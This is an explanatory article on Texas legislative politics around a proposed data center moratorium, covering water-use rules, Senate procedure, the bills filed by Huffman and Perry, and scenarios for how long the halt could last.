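The state still doesn't have complete figures of its own. In September, the PUC told senators that 155 of the 377 facilities it had surveyed (41 percent) had answered on time, up from the 28 responses it had reported earlier in the summer. At the same hearing, it said that evaporative systems use about 3.8 times as much water for cooling as closed loops, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Senator Charles Perry Files Legislation to Protect Texas Water Resources and Communities* (2026).

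Closed-loop cooling needs more electricity, and many power plants also use water. Public Citizen says perhaps two-thirds of the water for a gas-powered data center goes to generating its electricity. A rule that covers only cooling would leave out the water used by power plants.

Republicans agree that data centers should use less water, and they have a bill to require it. They haven't endorsed canceling contracts.

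### Who controls the Legislature

Democrats won the House for the first time in more than two decades and will have a majority of 83–67 or 84–66, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas Democrats already angling to be the next House speaker* (2026). The speaker decides which committees consider a bill and strongly influences which bills survive. Senfronia Thompson, a Houston Democrat who has served since 1973, announced on 6 November that she had enough votes to become speaker, according to The Texas Tribune's *Senfronia Thompson says she has the votes* (2026). Republicans have chosen Shelby Slawson as their candidate, but Thompson still looked likely to win in early December, according to Downey's *Katrina Pierson named chair of Texas House GOP Caucus* (2026).

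Vikki Goodwin, the Democratic lieutenant governor-elect, will preside over a Senate of 19 Republicans and 12 Democrats. But The Gilmer Mirror's *GOP state senators could emerge as last protectors of party power* (2026) explains that most of a lieutenant governor's influence comes from rules that senators adopt at the start of each session. Those rules let her predecessor, Dan Patrick, appoint committee chairs and choose which bills reached the floor. A simple majority can take these powers away from Goodwin, and Republicans have a strong incentive to do so.

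Senate Republicans have changed the rules to suit their numbers before. A bill once needed the support of two-thirds of the senators to reach a floor vote. Republicans lowered that to three-fifths in 2015, when they were one seat short of two-thirds, and to five-ninths in 2021. A bill now needs 18 of the 31 senators, so the 19 Republicans can bring one up on their own, while Democrats need Republican votes.

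Senate Republicans could prevent Hinojosa's condition for ending the moratorium from being met by passing nothing. That would hurt the data center industry more than her, and the industry would lobby them to pass something. Their better strategy may be to pass a moderate bill quickly and dare her to say it isn't enough. She could veto it, but she would be blocking the first real protections Texas had passed.

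### The bills filed so far

Lawmakers filed more than 1,200 bills on 9 November, the first day they could, according to Ardary's *Texas lawmakers waste no time filing bills for upcoming session* (2026). One was Huffman's bill to repeal the sales tax exemption, which Marley reported the same day in *Texas State Senator Joan Huffman files legislation* (2026). Huffman called the revenue loss "unsustainable", as she had in April, according to KXXV's *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (2026).

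Mesa counts Huffman among the bill's 23 backers in the Senate. At least four of them must be Democrats, because the Senate has only 19 Republicans. Twenty-three is also more than the 21 votes needed for a law to take effect immediately.

The Texas Constitution requires bills that raise revenue to start in the House, and repealing a tax exemption arguably raises revenue, so the bill has a procedural problem. A House member can solve it by filing an identical bill. A willing member shouldn't be hard to find, since Democrats hold the House majority and the Democratic governor-elect campaigned on the issue.

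Charles Perry, a Republican from Lubbock who chairs the Senate's water committee, filed Senate Bill 338 in mid-November. The bill would require new data centers to use closed-loop cooling or an equally efficient system, or to use water that people don't normally drink, such as seawater, brackish groundwater or wastewater from oil wells. Developers would have to disclose how much water they expect to need, and operators would have to report how much they use. The PUC could require buffer zones and limit noise and light. A project that didn't comply could lose its grid connection, some state approvals and its local tax abatement.

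Fourteen of the bill's 15 joint authors are Republicans, though Perry's announcement called the group a bipartisan coalition. Perry and the joint authors already make up a majority of the Senate, with 16 of its 31 members. The bill would meet part of Hinojosa's water demand and address some of her complaints about secrecy. It would give the PUC new powers over siting and leave counties with roughly the powers they have now.

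Some Republicans have supported going further. ABC13 Houston's *Texas Senate Committee members review law on tax breaks for data centers* (2026) reported that Kerwin asked Abbott in March for a temporary pause on large projects, and that agriculture commissioner Sid Miller has called for a one-year moratorium. Neither position seems to have much support among Senate Republicans, and a Senate bill to enact Hinojosa's moratorium would be harder to pass than Huffman's or Perry's.

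A deal that repealed the exemption, adopted Perry's water rules and wrote the PUC's cost rules into law looks achievable. It would mostly meet three of Hinojosa's six demands and a small part of two others. The main omissions would be union labor and a county's right to refuse data centers.

### How long the halt would last

The session opens on 12 January and can last 140 days, until 31 May. If Hinojosa declared data center bills an emergency, lawmakers could pass them during the first 60 days, which end on 12 March.

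The declaration wouldn't change the date a law took effect. A new law can't take effect until 90 days after the session ends unless two-thirds of the members of each chamber, 100 in the House and 21 in the Senate, vote to put it into effect sooner. Most bills set 1 September as their effective date. To reach two-thirds, Democrats would need the votes of 16 or 17 Republicans in the House and nine in the Senate.

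If the moratorium starts on 19 January and ends when a new law takes effect, these are the main possibilities:

| What lawmakers do | End of the halt | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Pass an emergency bill by two-thirds, signed on the session's 60th day | 12 March 2027 | 52 days |
| Pass a bill by two-thirds at the end of the session, signed on the last possible day | 20 June 2027 | 152 days |
| Pass a bill with less than two-thirds | 1 September 2027 | 225 days |
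| Pass nothing until the next regular session, then a bill with less than two-thirds | 1 September 2029 | 956 days |

The first case would require lawmakers to move unusually fast, because new committees often take weeks to start work. It is most plausible for the tax repeal, which already has enough support in the Senate. But unless Hinojosa accepted a single law as the protection she promised, the halt would continue while lawmakers worked on the others.

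In the third case, she could shorten the halt by ending it when she signed the law. Approvals would then resume by 20 June at the latest. Developers might have ten weeks to get projects approved under the old rules, which is the kind of rush she said in July she wanted to prevent.

The halt could also last longer under a strict reading of her promise. Perry's bill would leave buffer zones and noise limits to the PUC, which would write the rules after the law took effect. The commission was still working on connection standards more than a year after lawmakers passed Senate Bill 6. If approvals had to wait for similar rules, the halt could easily last into late 2028.

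The first case would hardly matter for the imaginary 500 MW campus, because ERCOT isn't due to report the Batch Zero results until 9 April. In the third case, the developer could learn in April how much power the campus can have, then wait nearly five months for any approval covered by the halt. A campus that didn't expect to open until 2029 might absorb that delay while its utility planned the lines. If the halt lasted until September 2029, the tenant would probably go to another state.

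If the session ends without a law, Hinojosa could call lawmakers back in June. A bill that passed in a 30-day special session with less than two-thirds support would take effect in late September, so the halt would last about 250 days. If lawmakers again passed no law, she would have to either lift the halt without the laws she had promised or defend it for another 18 months, until the Legislature met again in January 2029.
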